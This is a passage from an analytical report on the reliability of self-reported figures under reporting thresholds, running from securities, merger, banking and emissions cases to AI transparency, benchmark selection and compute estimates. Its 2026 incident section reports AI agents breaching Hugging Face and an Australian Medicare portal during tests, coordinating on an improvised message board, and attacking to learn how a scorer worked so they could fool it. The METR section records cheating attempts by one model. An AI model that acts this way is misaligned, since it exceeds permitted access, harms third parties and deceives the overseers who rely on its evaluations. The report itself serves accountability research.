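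The companies outside the rule invested less than the comparison group, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares in outside hands. The SEC measured float on the last business day of the second fiscal quarter, and in that quarter these companies also published more bad news and reported lower earnings. A company can cut investment or time bad news without reporting a false figure. Cutting investment actually shrinks the company, while well-timed bad news lowers the share price for a few weeks and leaves the business much as it was.

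Gao and colleagues could not tell whether managers were saving shareholders money or protecting themselves from closer scrutiny. Companies in the comparison group were also larger, with a median float of $91 million against $25 million after the act, so part of the effect could come from something else that affected small companies differently in those years.

### Mergers and cash deposits

Raising a reporting threshold can exempt firms that have changed nothing about their behavior. Companies in the United States must notify the antitrust authorities before a merger above a certain size. In 2001, the minimum rose from $15 million to $50 million (*The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*). *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) found that antitrust investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes almost all of the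 rise to companies responding to the weaker scrutiny.

Stapp (2019) objects in his title, *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, that a count of mergers doesn't establish that they harmed anyone. Research on American dialysis clinics, summarised in Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*, partly answers this objection. It found that exempt mergers almost completely escaped enforcement, concentrated local markets and made care worse. Requiring clinics to report every merger between 1996 and 2017 would have produced about $2 billion in benefits at a cost of $10 million. Dialysis may be an extreme case, since patients need treatment several times a week and can't travel far for it. But the threshold goes up every year, and the vast majority of American mergers no longer undergo review, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions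 and Product Market Competition* (2021).

People can avoid a reporting threshold by splitting what it counts into smaller amounts, as some bank customers do with cash. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so a customer with $27,000 might deposit $9,000 on each of three days. Congress made this splitting, known as structuring, a crime in 1986, even when the money is honestly earned. In 1994 the Supreme Court decided that prosecutors had to prove the customer knew that splitting was illegal, and Congress removed that requirement within the year. Banks must also add up a customer's cash transactions over a day and report suspicious patterns of smaller ones.

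The evidence on deposits comes mostly from prosecutions and seizures, so it does not show how many people split deposits without getting caught. It does suggest that splitting is a poor sign of other wrongdoing. In 2017 the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of structuring investigations and found that the money came from lawful sources in about nine out of ten. A shopkeeper might keep deposits small to avoid paperwork, or because the shop's insurance covers only $10,000 in cash.

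### Who pays the auditor: the Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on the accuracy of reports comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which visits three times a year to measure pollutants in the air and water. The plant chose and paid the auditor. Under the rules, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their certificate for a false report. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

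*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that tested a different arrangement. The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these private audits in two industrial regions, and randomly put about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
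- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report said.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, with the same methods at the same spot, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the staff would repeat.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

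At the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants under the old rules. Their results differed most clearly from those of the auditors hired by the plants when measuring airborne particles. The auditors reported 93 per cent of the plants as within the limit, and 73 per cent as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found only 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent over the limit.

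The repeat checks did not cluster below the limit as the auditors' readings had. They would have if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or if the regulator had set the limit where most plants already were. The auditors' readings alone could not have ruled out either explanation. The checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had. Apparently it was cheaper to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure a low one, so the invented readings understated pollution at some plants and overstated it at others.

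The table covers all the pollutants. The figures for assigned auditors are calculated from the study's estimates.

| Readings at or below the legal limit | Plant hired the auditor | Auditor assigned at random |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | About 85% | About 67% |
| According to the repeat checks | 56% | About 62% |
| Falsely reported as compliant | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules removed about 80 per cent of the false reports of compliance. Several firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution where it had been assigned, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors. Six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Nearly all of that reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely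 changed. Honest reports probably changed behaviour where plants expected a serious penalty, since the regulator ordered or threatened closure in over 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10 per cent where the excess was less than half the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, the fixed fee and repeat checks together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the bonus was not randomised. About 30 per cent of plants filed no audit in a given year under either system. Two years is also too short to see whether auditors and checkers would eventually have colluded. The scheme cost about $1,300 per plant, against benefits that the researchers tentatively put at $7,300.

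### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

Anyone who repeated the measurement in Gujarat could expose the false figure, but repeating the official laboratory test would not have exposed Volkswagen's. From 2009 the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and then switched the emissions controls fully on. On the road the software turned the controls down, and the cars gave off far more nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog.

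The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, found this by accident. It hoped to show that diesel cars sold under strict American rules were clean, and paid engineers at West Virginia University to test three of them: a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The engineers fitted each car with portable measuring equipment and drove it in ordinary traffic, taking the Passat from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. Both Volkswagens had passed in the laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit, which made faulty equipment an unlikely explanation.

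The university published its results in May 2014 without accusing anyone of cheating. Volkswagen blamed technical faults when it answered regulators and recalled the cars for a software update, but California's air regulator tested them again and found they still exceeded the emissions limit. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, when regulators were threatening to withhold approval of its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

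Three cars were enough to start this because the discrepancy was so large and the engineers measured emissions directly. Official testers had run the standard test for years without noticing anything wrong, since the results were accurate under test conditions.

### What carries over to AI

The French case is the closest parallel to an AI developer's compute total, because companies calculate both figures themselves. It suggests that false reporting is likely where enforcement is weak, even if firms barely change their real size. French researchers could compare two sets of government records, but the American states do not collect compute totals. Cloud companies' records might one day serve as a second source.

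A developer that delayed a contract until January to stay under the revenue threshold would be acting much like the listed companies with a float near $75 million that moved bad news into the quarter when their float was measured. Gao and colleagues could study those companies because listed companies publish their float and filing status, but private AI developers don't have to publish anything comparable.

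Even with complete data, AI has too few developers for a bunching test to work well. If ten developers' largest models took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each would have a one-in-eight chance of being in the band just below the threshold, between 8.4 × 10^25 and 10^26. A researcher would need to find at least four of the ten in that band to rule out chance at the usual 5 per cent level. If two developers had deliberately cut back into the band and the other eight were still spread at random, the test would detect the bunching only about a quarter of the time. With a thousand developers and the same share cutting back, the band would hold about 300 instead of the expected 125, and the excess would be easy to detect.

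Raising a state's AI thresholds would probably have a smaller effect than the merger evidence suggests. Antitrust authorities can go to court to block a merger they learn about, so a company that escapes notification gains more than a developer that escapes a duty to publish. Wollmann's finding that investigations nearly stopped is more relevant, because a regulator that no longer receives reports on smaller developers would have little reason to look at those developers. The states already have a counterpart to the rules on deposits, since they add up the stages of a model's training much as banks add up a customer's cash.

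The Gujarat result should concern anyone relying on an AI audit where the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Repeat checks of a training run would be harder to arrange than in Gujarat, where the colleges could return to the same chimney ten days later. Nobody can observe a training run after it has finished, and running it again could cost tens of millions of dollars, so a checker would need the original logs. Tests of what a model can do are easier to repeat, as long as the checker gets the same version, with the same safeguards, that the developer tested.

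Outsiders can also test a released model in ordinary use, under conditions the developer did not choose, as the engineers did with the Passat. Such testing matters most for the largest developers. They are so far above the compute and revenue thresholds that a false total would rarely change their duties, but a misleading test result could hide a dangerous model.

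## What outside checks of published AI figures have found

Outsiders can't measure a training run directly, as the West Virginia engineers measured a car's exhaust, so they check AI companies' figures in other ways. Some score how much each company discloses, some look for results that a company obtained but did not publish, and some recalculate figures from other public information. Most of these checks are better at detecting missing figures than false ones.

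### How much companies disclose

The broadest check is a yearly index run by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main models. The questions cover the data, computing and money that went into each model, how the company tested it, and how people use it. Seven companies filled in their own reports. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89 per cent of the time. Each company could then respond, and the responses raised the average score by almost 10 points.

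The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Nine questions were about computing, including how many operations the final training run took, what hardware it used and how long it lasted. IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, answered all nine. DeepSeek answered four, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney answered none.

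Only IBM and Writer gave a figure for the compute of the final training run, and both models are probably below every legal compute threshold. IBM's cost figures are for a model with 8 billion parameters, which would take about 1.4 × 10^24 operations to train even if it were trained on 30 trillion tokens. Writer spent about $6 million on computing, enough for slightly less than 10^25 operations at Heim and Koessler's prices. Wan and colleagues found that the developers of the models thought to have used the most compute were the least open about it, so the index contains almost no compute figures for the companies the laws are meant to cover.

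The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this exaggerates the change because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 questions, kept only nine unchanged, made several others stricter, and scored a different group of companies. Participation is better evidence of a decline. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74 per cent of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024, and 30 per cent in 2025. At least one company, AI21 Labs, also stopped reporting total compute. It reported 6 × 10^23 operations for its 2024 model and gave no total for its 2025 one.

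A high score shows that a company answered, but the answers may still be wrong. IBM would have scored 95 even if its compute total had been wrong by a factor of ten. A company can also earn a point by explaining that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it. Scoring ended before California's SB 53 took effect, so the index measures what companies disclosed when US state law hardly required them to.

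The index found that companies publish test results much more often than the means to check them. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. None disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data. Only four companies tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out, and only IBM did so in a form that others could reproduce.

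Hardware is just as poorly documented. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, looked at its 4,000 most popular models in May 2026. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, used a program to search each model's description, code and research paper for signs of the chips used in training. They found none for at least 40 per cent of the models. The true share could be lower if the program missed some mentions, or higher because it treated references to Nvidia's CUDA software as strong evidence, and some of those may only concern how to run the finished model. The same study notes that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, has training hardware on record for only 38 per cent of notable closed models. Outsiders cannot calculate compute from the hardware without knowing the chip type.

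### California's training-data law

Companies disclose even less about training data than about compute. On the index's five questions about the size and make-up of the data, they averaged 15 per cent, and eight companies answered none. Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI offered to Californians to post a summary of their training datasets, including the sources, the approximate size, and whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material. The law applies regardless of the model's compute.

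xAI, which had scored zero on both of the index's main data topics, sued the state a few days before the law took effect. It argued that the summaries would force it to give up trade secrets and to speak against its will, and that the law was too vague to follow. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The trade-secret argument has some force, because AB 2013 lacks the explicit permission to black out secrets that SB 53 gives. But a summary can describe a source in general terms without revealing how the company selected or cleaned the data, which is probably the more valuable secret.

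AB 2013 does not provide for anyone to check developers' training data summaries. An outsider can sometimes show that a summary is incomplete by getting the model to reproduce long passages from a source the developer left out. Failing to get such passages does not show that the source was unused, since a model may be unable to reproduce a book it was trained on.

### Choosing the best of several scores

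An accurate published score can still mislead if the developer obtained many scores and released only the best. The clearest evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 per cent of their contests.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of about two million of these contests. It found that some companies were testing several unreleased versions of a model at once and could publish whichever score they chose. It traced 27 versions tested between January and March 2025 to Meta, all tested shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta's total was 43 when a separate leaderboard for images was included.

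Choosing the best score exaggerates a model's quality even if all the versions are identical, because each rating contains random error from the votes it happened to receive. On average,

excess in the best score ≈ c × standard deviation of the error

where c grows slowly with the number of versions. It is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other companies' models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high.

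The size of the effect is disputed. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues' simulations gave much larger gains, but their paper reports them inconsistently, giving about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for twenty in another. By the formula, LMArena's figure implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, while the simulated gains imply 65 and 27 respectively. LMArena objects that Singh and colleagues chose the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. The objection looks right, and random error alone could hardly produce a gain of 100 points.

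But when Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 38 points apart, with nine models in between. LMArena argues that helping a developer find its best version is a benefit, and the gain from choosing a better version would persist as new votes came in. This argument is fair if the public gets the winning version, but in April 2025 Meta advertised a high Arena rating for Llama 4 Maverick that belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version Meta had released ranked far lower when the site tested it. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, so this was favourable framing more than falsehood.

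Both sides had an interest in the argument, since many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. The site has since changed some of its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still lets developers test several versions privately, but it marks the winner's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. A developer that wants a rating before release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are the same. These rules address random error and switched versions. But the losing versions' scores still go only to the developer, so readers do not learn how many attempts preceded a good result.

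### One model, three time horizons

Even an evaluator that publishes everything has to decide what counts as a success. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found cheating in some attempts. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways.

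| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three describe the same attempts. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieves within the rules, but probably understates its ability, since a model that cheated might have completed the task honestly. Counting it as success mixes skill at the task with skill at fooling the scorer. Excluding attempts that involved cheating avoids both problems but removes the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the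 three estimates robust.

METR published all three figures, so it did not report selectively. But a developer that ran the same tests could truthfully put any one of them in its transparency report, and a reader can't learn much from that figure without knowing the scoring rule.

METR's estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When it moved to a larger set in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, although the models had not changed (METR, 2026). METR's result for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an ordinary one without a cheating problem, had a central estimate of 162 minutes and a range from 75 to 350 minutes, roughly a factor of two either way.

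That evaluation also shows the limits of METR's independence. METR disclosed in its report that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it before publication. A developer with that right could delay or soften an unwelcome finding, and outsiders would have trouble noticing, because results can also be missing for innocent reasons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that METR sometimes measures models late or skips them because its capacity is limited.

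### Estimating compute from outside

Epoch AI keeps the best-known public database of training compute. If a developer has published a model's parameter and token counts, or its chips and training time, Epoch calculates compute with the same formulas that developers use. Otherwise, it relies on weaker evidence, such as benchmark scores, the finished model's price and speed, and news reports about the data centre. Epoch grades its estimates by their uncertainty. It expects 90 per cent of "confident" estimates to be within a factor of three of the true value, with a factor of ten for "likely" and about thirty for "speculative".

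A factor of three is a wide margin of error near a legal threshold. If Epoch's estimate for a model is 6 × 10^25 operations, the true figure could be anywhere from 2 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the model has about a one-in-five chance of being over the American states' threshold of 10^26, or more than one in three if the margin is a factor of ten. An outsider would need a "confident" estimate of at least 3 × 10^26 to be 95 per cent sure that a model is over the threshold.

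Outside estimates are more useful for comparing models from one company. In 2025 Epoch concluded that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier. OpenAI has published neither total. GPT-4.5 was slow and very expensive to use, which suggests an unusually large model, and Epoch argued that OpenAI had since found it could gain more by adding reinforcement learning to a smaller one. But outsiders can hardly see how much reinforcement learning OpenAI used, and if it was far more than Epoch supposed, GPT-5 could have taken more compute than GPT-4.5.

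A developer that crossed the states' threshold with one model would not have to produce a transparency report for a more capable successor that fell below it. There is no sign that OpenAI chose GPT-5's size to avoid reporting, since it released the model before California passed its law.

### What DeepSeek's cost left out

Outsiders can do much better when a developer publishes its inputs. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model, from December 2024, states that the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. The report also puts the main training run at 2.66 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. At their 16-bit peak of about 10^15 operations a second, the chips could have done 9.6 × 10^24 operations in that time, so they ran at about 34 per cent of peak. (DeepSeek did much of the work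 in 8-bit arithmetic, for which the peak is twice as high and the rate about 17 per cent.)

Both rates are plausible, so the published figures are consistent with each other. If DeepSeek had claimed a tenth of the chip-hours, the chips would have had to work faster than is physically possible. Outsiders can confirm the parameter count because DeepSeek released the weights, but they can't confirm the token count. The figures would still be consistent if DeepSeek had actually used twice as many tokens and twice as many chip-hours as it reported.

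DeepSeek calculated a training cost of $5.6 million by assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour for all 2.79 million chip-hours of training, including the later stages. DeepSeek said it had not counted earlier research. The figure also leaves out salaries and the difference between the cost of renting chips and owning them. Many news reports still treated it as the cost of building the model, and some compared it with American companies' entire budgets.

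Two companies' answers to the transparency index give a rough idea of how much more a whole project costs than its final training run. IBM put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter model at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run. Writer reported a total of $7 million to $8 million, including $6 million for computing. If DeepSeek's final run made up between a fifth and four-fifths of its total, the project cost between $7 million and $28 million. It may well have cost more, because DeepSeek was developing new training methods and would have needed many experiments. The company later gave a figure of $294,000 for training its reasoning model R1, but this covers even less of the total because it excludes the cost of V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1.

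### What Google's energy figure left out

In August 2025 Google published an estimate that its Gemini assistant uses a median of 0.24 watt-hours to answer a text prompt, about as much energy as a television uses in nine seconds. Google counted more than many earlier estimates had, including idle backup machines and data-centre cooling. But it left out the energy used by model training, networks outside its data centres and the user's own device, and the figure does not cover images or video.

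The median is also a poor guide to total consumption, because a few very demanding prompts can use most of the energy without changing the median. If 90 prompts out of 100 each used 0.24 watt-hours and the other ten each used 5, the median would be 0.24 but the average would be 0.72. Google published neither the average nor the number of prompts, so outsiders cannot multiply the two to get a total. Wan and colleagues make a similar complaint about per-prompt figures in general.

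Outsiders can check Google's figure only roughly. Earlier in 2025, Epoch estimated that a typical question to ChatGPT used about 0.3 watt-hours, based on the likely size of the model and the power its chips draw. The two figures describe different companies' systems, but they are close enough that Google's is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten, though outsiders could not detect an error of 50 per cent.

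### How many models are above the thresholds

Regulators also rely on outside estimates to judge how many models a rule will cover. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from Epoch's April 2025 estimates of about 30 public models above 10^25 operations and two above 10^26. They assumed that the computing power available for AI would grow about fourfold a year, that developers would spend 30 to 40 per cent of it on training models for release, and that they would divide this between large and small models much as they had from 2017 to 2023. The table gives the median forecast of the total number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90 per cent interval in brackets.

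| End of year | Above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

Kumar and Manning checked their method by applying it to 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their intervals. They had used the same years to set up the method, which makes this weaker support than it sounds. Their data also covers only models that Epoch considers notable, so the medians are more likely to be too low than too high. However, some of the models will be outside a given law's reach, such as those released only in China. They also forecast the number of models, while the states regulate developers, several of which will train more than one model.

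If the forecast is roughly right, a regulator that could review every model above 10^26 by hand in 2025 would have about ten times as many to review by 2028. Kumar and Manning considered an alternative, a moving threshold that would cover models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, or about 15 new models each year. But the regulator would need a reliable figure for the largest run, and the companies that train the largest models disclose the least about them.

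### What outsiders can test, and how precisely

The precision in this table assumes a competent outsider with no access to the company's records.

| Reported quantity | What an outsider can compare it with | Approximate precision |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters of an open model | The released weights | Exact |
| Training compute, if the developer publishes its inputs | Parameters and tokens, or chips and time | Within a factor of 3, and often closer if the inputs are true |
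| Training compute, if it publishes nothing | Price, speed, test scores and news reports | Within a factor of 10 to 30 |
| Cost of the whole project | Very little | Only a lower limit |
| Arena rating | New votes on the released model | Within about 20 points, and closer with more votes |
| Time horizon | METR's own tests | Within a factor of 2 in a good case |
| Energy per prompt | Calculations from chip specifications | Within a factor of several |

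Most of the figures that can be tested describe a finished product that outsiders can download or use, but repeating a test is still hard. Ríos and colleagues cite work by Epoch in which one open model, GLM-4.6, scored from about 0 to 85 per cent on the same science questions, depending on which company ran it. The weights were supposed to be identical, so the difference came from how each company set up its hardware and software. An outsider who gets a lower score than the developer must first rule out a poor set-up before suspecting the developer of misreporting.

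Outsiders find it much harder to check what happened inside the company, including discarded results, most incidents and much of the training after the main run. For example, an outsider who knew Larkmoor's parameter and token counts would conclude that its model was below 10^26. Only the records of Larkmoor, or of whoever supplied its chips, would show the reinforcement learning that took the total over the threshold.

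## Disputed and late disclosures in 2026

Outsiders can rarely see incidents inside an AI company, but several became public in stages during 2026, so the companies' first accounts can be compared with later ones. Most involved AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks on their own) that got into other organisations' systems during tests. For each case, this section describes what happened, who knew and when, who disclosed it first, what the first account left out, and how the company explains itself. The year's first dispute, however, was about how a company interpreted its own framework.

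### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In early February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. In the system card, the safety report released with it, OpenAI said this was the first launch it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous abilities. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. It said the rating meant "activating the associated safeguards".

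The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that some of those safeguards were missing. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to the group, OpenAI's framework requires special protections at that level of cyber risk to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group saw no sign that OpenAI had put these protections in place before release. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so releasing the model without the protections could be a violation.

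OpenAI replied that it had not needed the extra protections because, on its reading, they apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the system card. The model had not shown such autonomy in OpenAI's tests or in the judgement of its internal experts, but OpenAI also said it has no definitive way to measure this ability and relies on substitute tests.

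Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the rankings for autonomous work. It added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. The group's newsletter, modelrepublic, lists the case under "Evading the rules" in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

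The complaint about timing seems the strongest, because OpenAI could easily have fixed the wording. According to the law firm Goodwin, SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. OpenAI instead put the condition in a system card, presenting it as what the framework had always meant rather than as a change that would have to be published.

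Both sides agree that OpenAI rated the model High, and OpenAI did not claim to have applied the extra protections. They disagree over a text that OpenAI wrote and an ability that OpenAI measured, so a regulator would have trouble showing that OpenAI's reading was wrong. California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, after OpenAI's models had broken into another company, some experts again asked whether OpenAI had properly implemented its protections against misbehaving models, this time for models it used internally.

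### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the company had contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know which model was responsible. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible and had broken in during an internal test of their hacking ability.

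OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the fullest account of who knew what:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some unauthorised internet access.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July staff opened a security incident after another alert, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how much the agents were communicating. Tests resumed on 7 July.
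- From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face.
- On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data were affected.
- On 19 July OpenAI received another alert. The next day it connected the activity with the breach and told Hugging Face.

OpenAI therefore went public within about a day of making the connection, but that was a week after the breach had ended. Unnamed sources had already said this in July, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. OpenAI now concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

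OpenAI's first account, on 21 July, included none of those earlier warnings. It said that OpenAI's security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which fits the alert of 19 July but could lead readers to think that OpenAI noticed the activity before Hugging Face did. OpenAI called the findings preliminary and added to them in stages. On 28 July it said that the models had also used four accounts on four other services during the breach, and a few more in other tests. Fortune (2026) contrasted that week's seven-bullet-point update with Hugging Face's 23-page report. OpenAI described the agents' message board at a security conference on 5 August, and the warnings from May to July appeared in the technical report.

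Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that even that report left out the instructions OpenAI's researchers had given the agents. OpenAI did not answer her question about those instructions.

In *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird accused OpenAI of downplaying the breach and being vague about it. The accusation of vagueness is fair for the first account, which didn't say when OpenAI itself discovered the breach. The accusation of downplaying is weaker, since OpenAI had called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" from the start.

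The first account was also wrong, or at least incomplete, about why the models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said that they did it to get the answers to the test. Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later found that the models could already produce the answers and had attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Nobody has shown that OpenAI knew this in July. Any rule that requires reports within days will collect some honest mistakes of this kind.

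OpenAI limited what the outside researchers could examine. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain that OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning in May. OpenAI's own investigation was also outside their scope, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

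The investigators admitted knowing that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They said this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings. Their report gives a detailed independent account of what the agents did, but the only detailed account of what OpenAI's staff knew comes from OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for investigators to be able to interview staff, read complete records and run the models themselves.

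### The Medicare portal

While reviewing its records after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI found that another agent had got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The agent had been researching medical spending for an internal test. It obtained some non-public statistics, but OpenAI says the agent saw no personal health records.

The agent's access occurred on 18 June US time, and OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September Australian time, 84 days later by local dates (83 in a single time zone). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents that a minister tabled in parliament in November, shows that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The access went unnoticed for up to 55 days, and OpenAI then waited at least 29 more before telling anyone in Australia.

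OpenAI first reported the breach by emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address where the public reports security flaws. OpenAI called the matter a "security vulnerability", which drew attention to the weakness in the agency's server, but it also explained that an OpenAI model had used the weakness to read internal files, and offered a briefing. Agency staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the Prime Minister's office heard after nine days, so the government was responsible for some of the delay. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach to the public in late September.

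Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the way it notified the government unacceptable. OpenAI attributed the delay after its discovery to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That could explain the last 29 days but not the first 55. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, gave up much of this defence at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, when he apologised and said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

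### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic also found breaches late. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). At least one breach therefore went undisclosed for at least three months, longer than in the Medicare case. Braddish reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI model hacked three companies during safety testing* that the company attributed the breaches to a mistake that gave the models internet access.

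Meta disclosed a similar incident at about the same time. Google confirmed one only after press reports. According to Mission Local, Reuters also linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents took over a German website, before OpenAI had publicly mentioned it.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the affected organisation learned | When the public learned, and from whom |
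|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| German website (OpenAI) | May | Unknown | Unknown | September, from Reuters |
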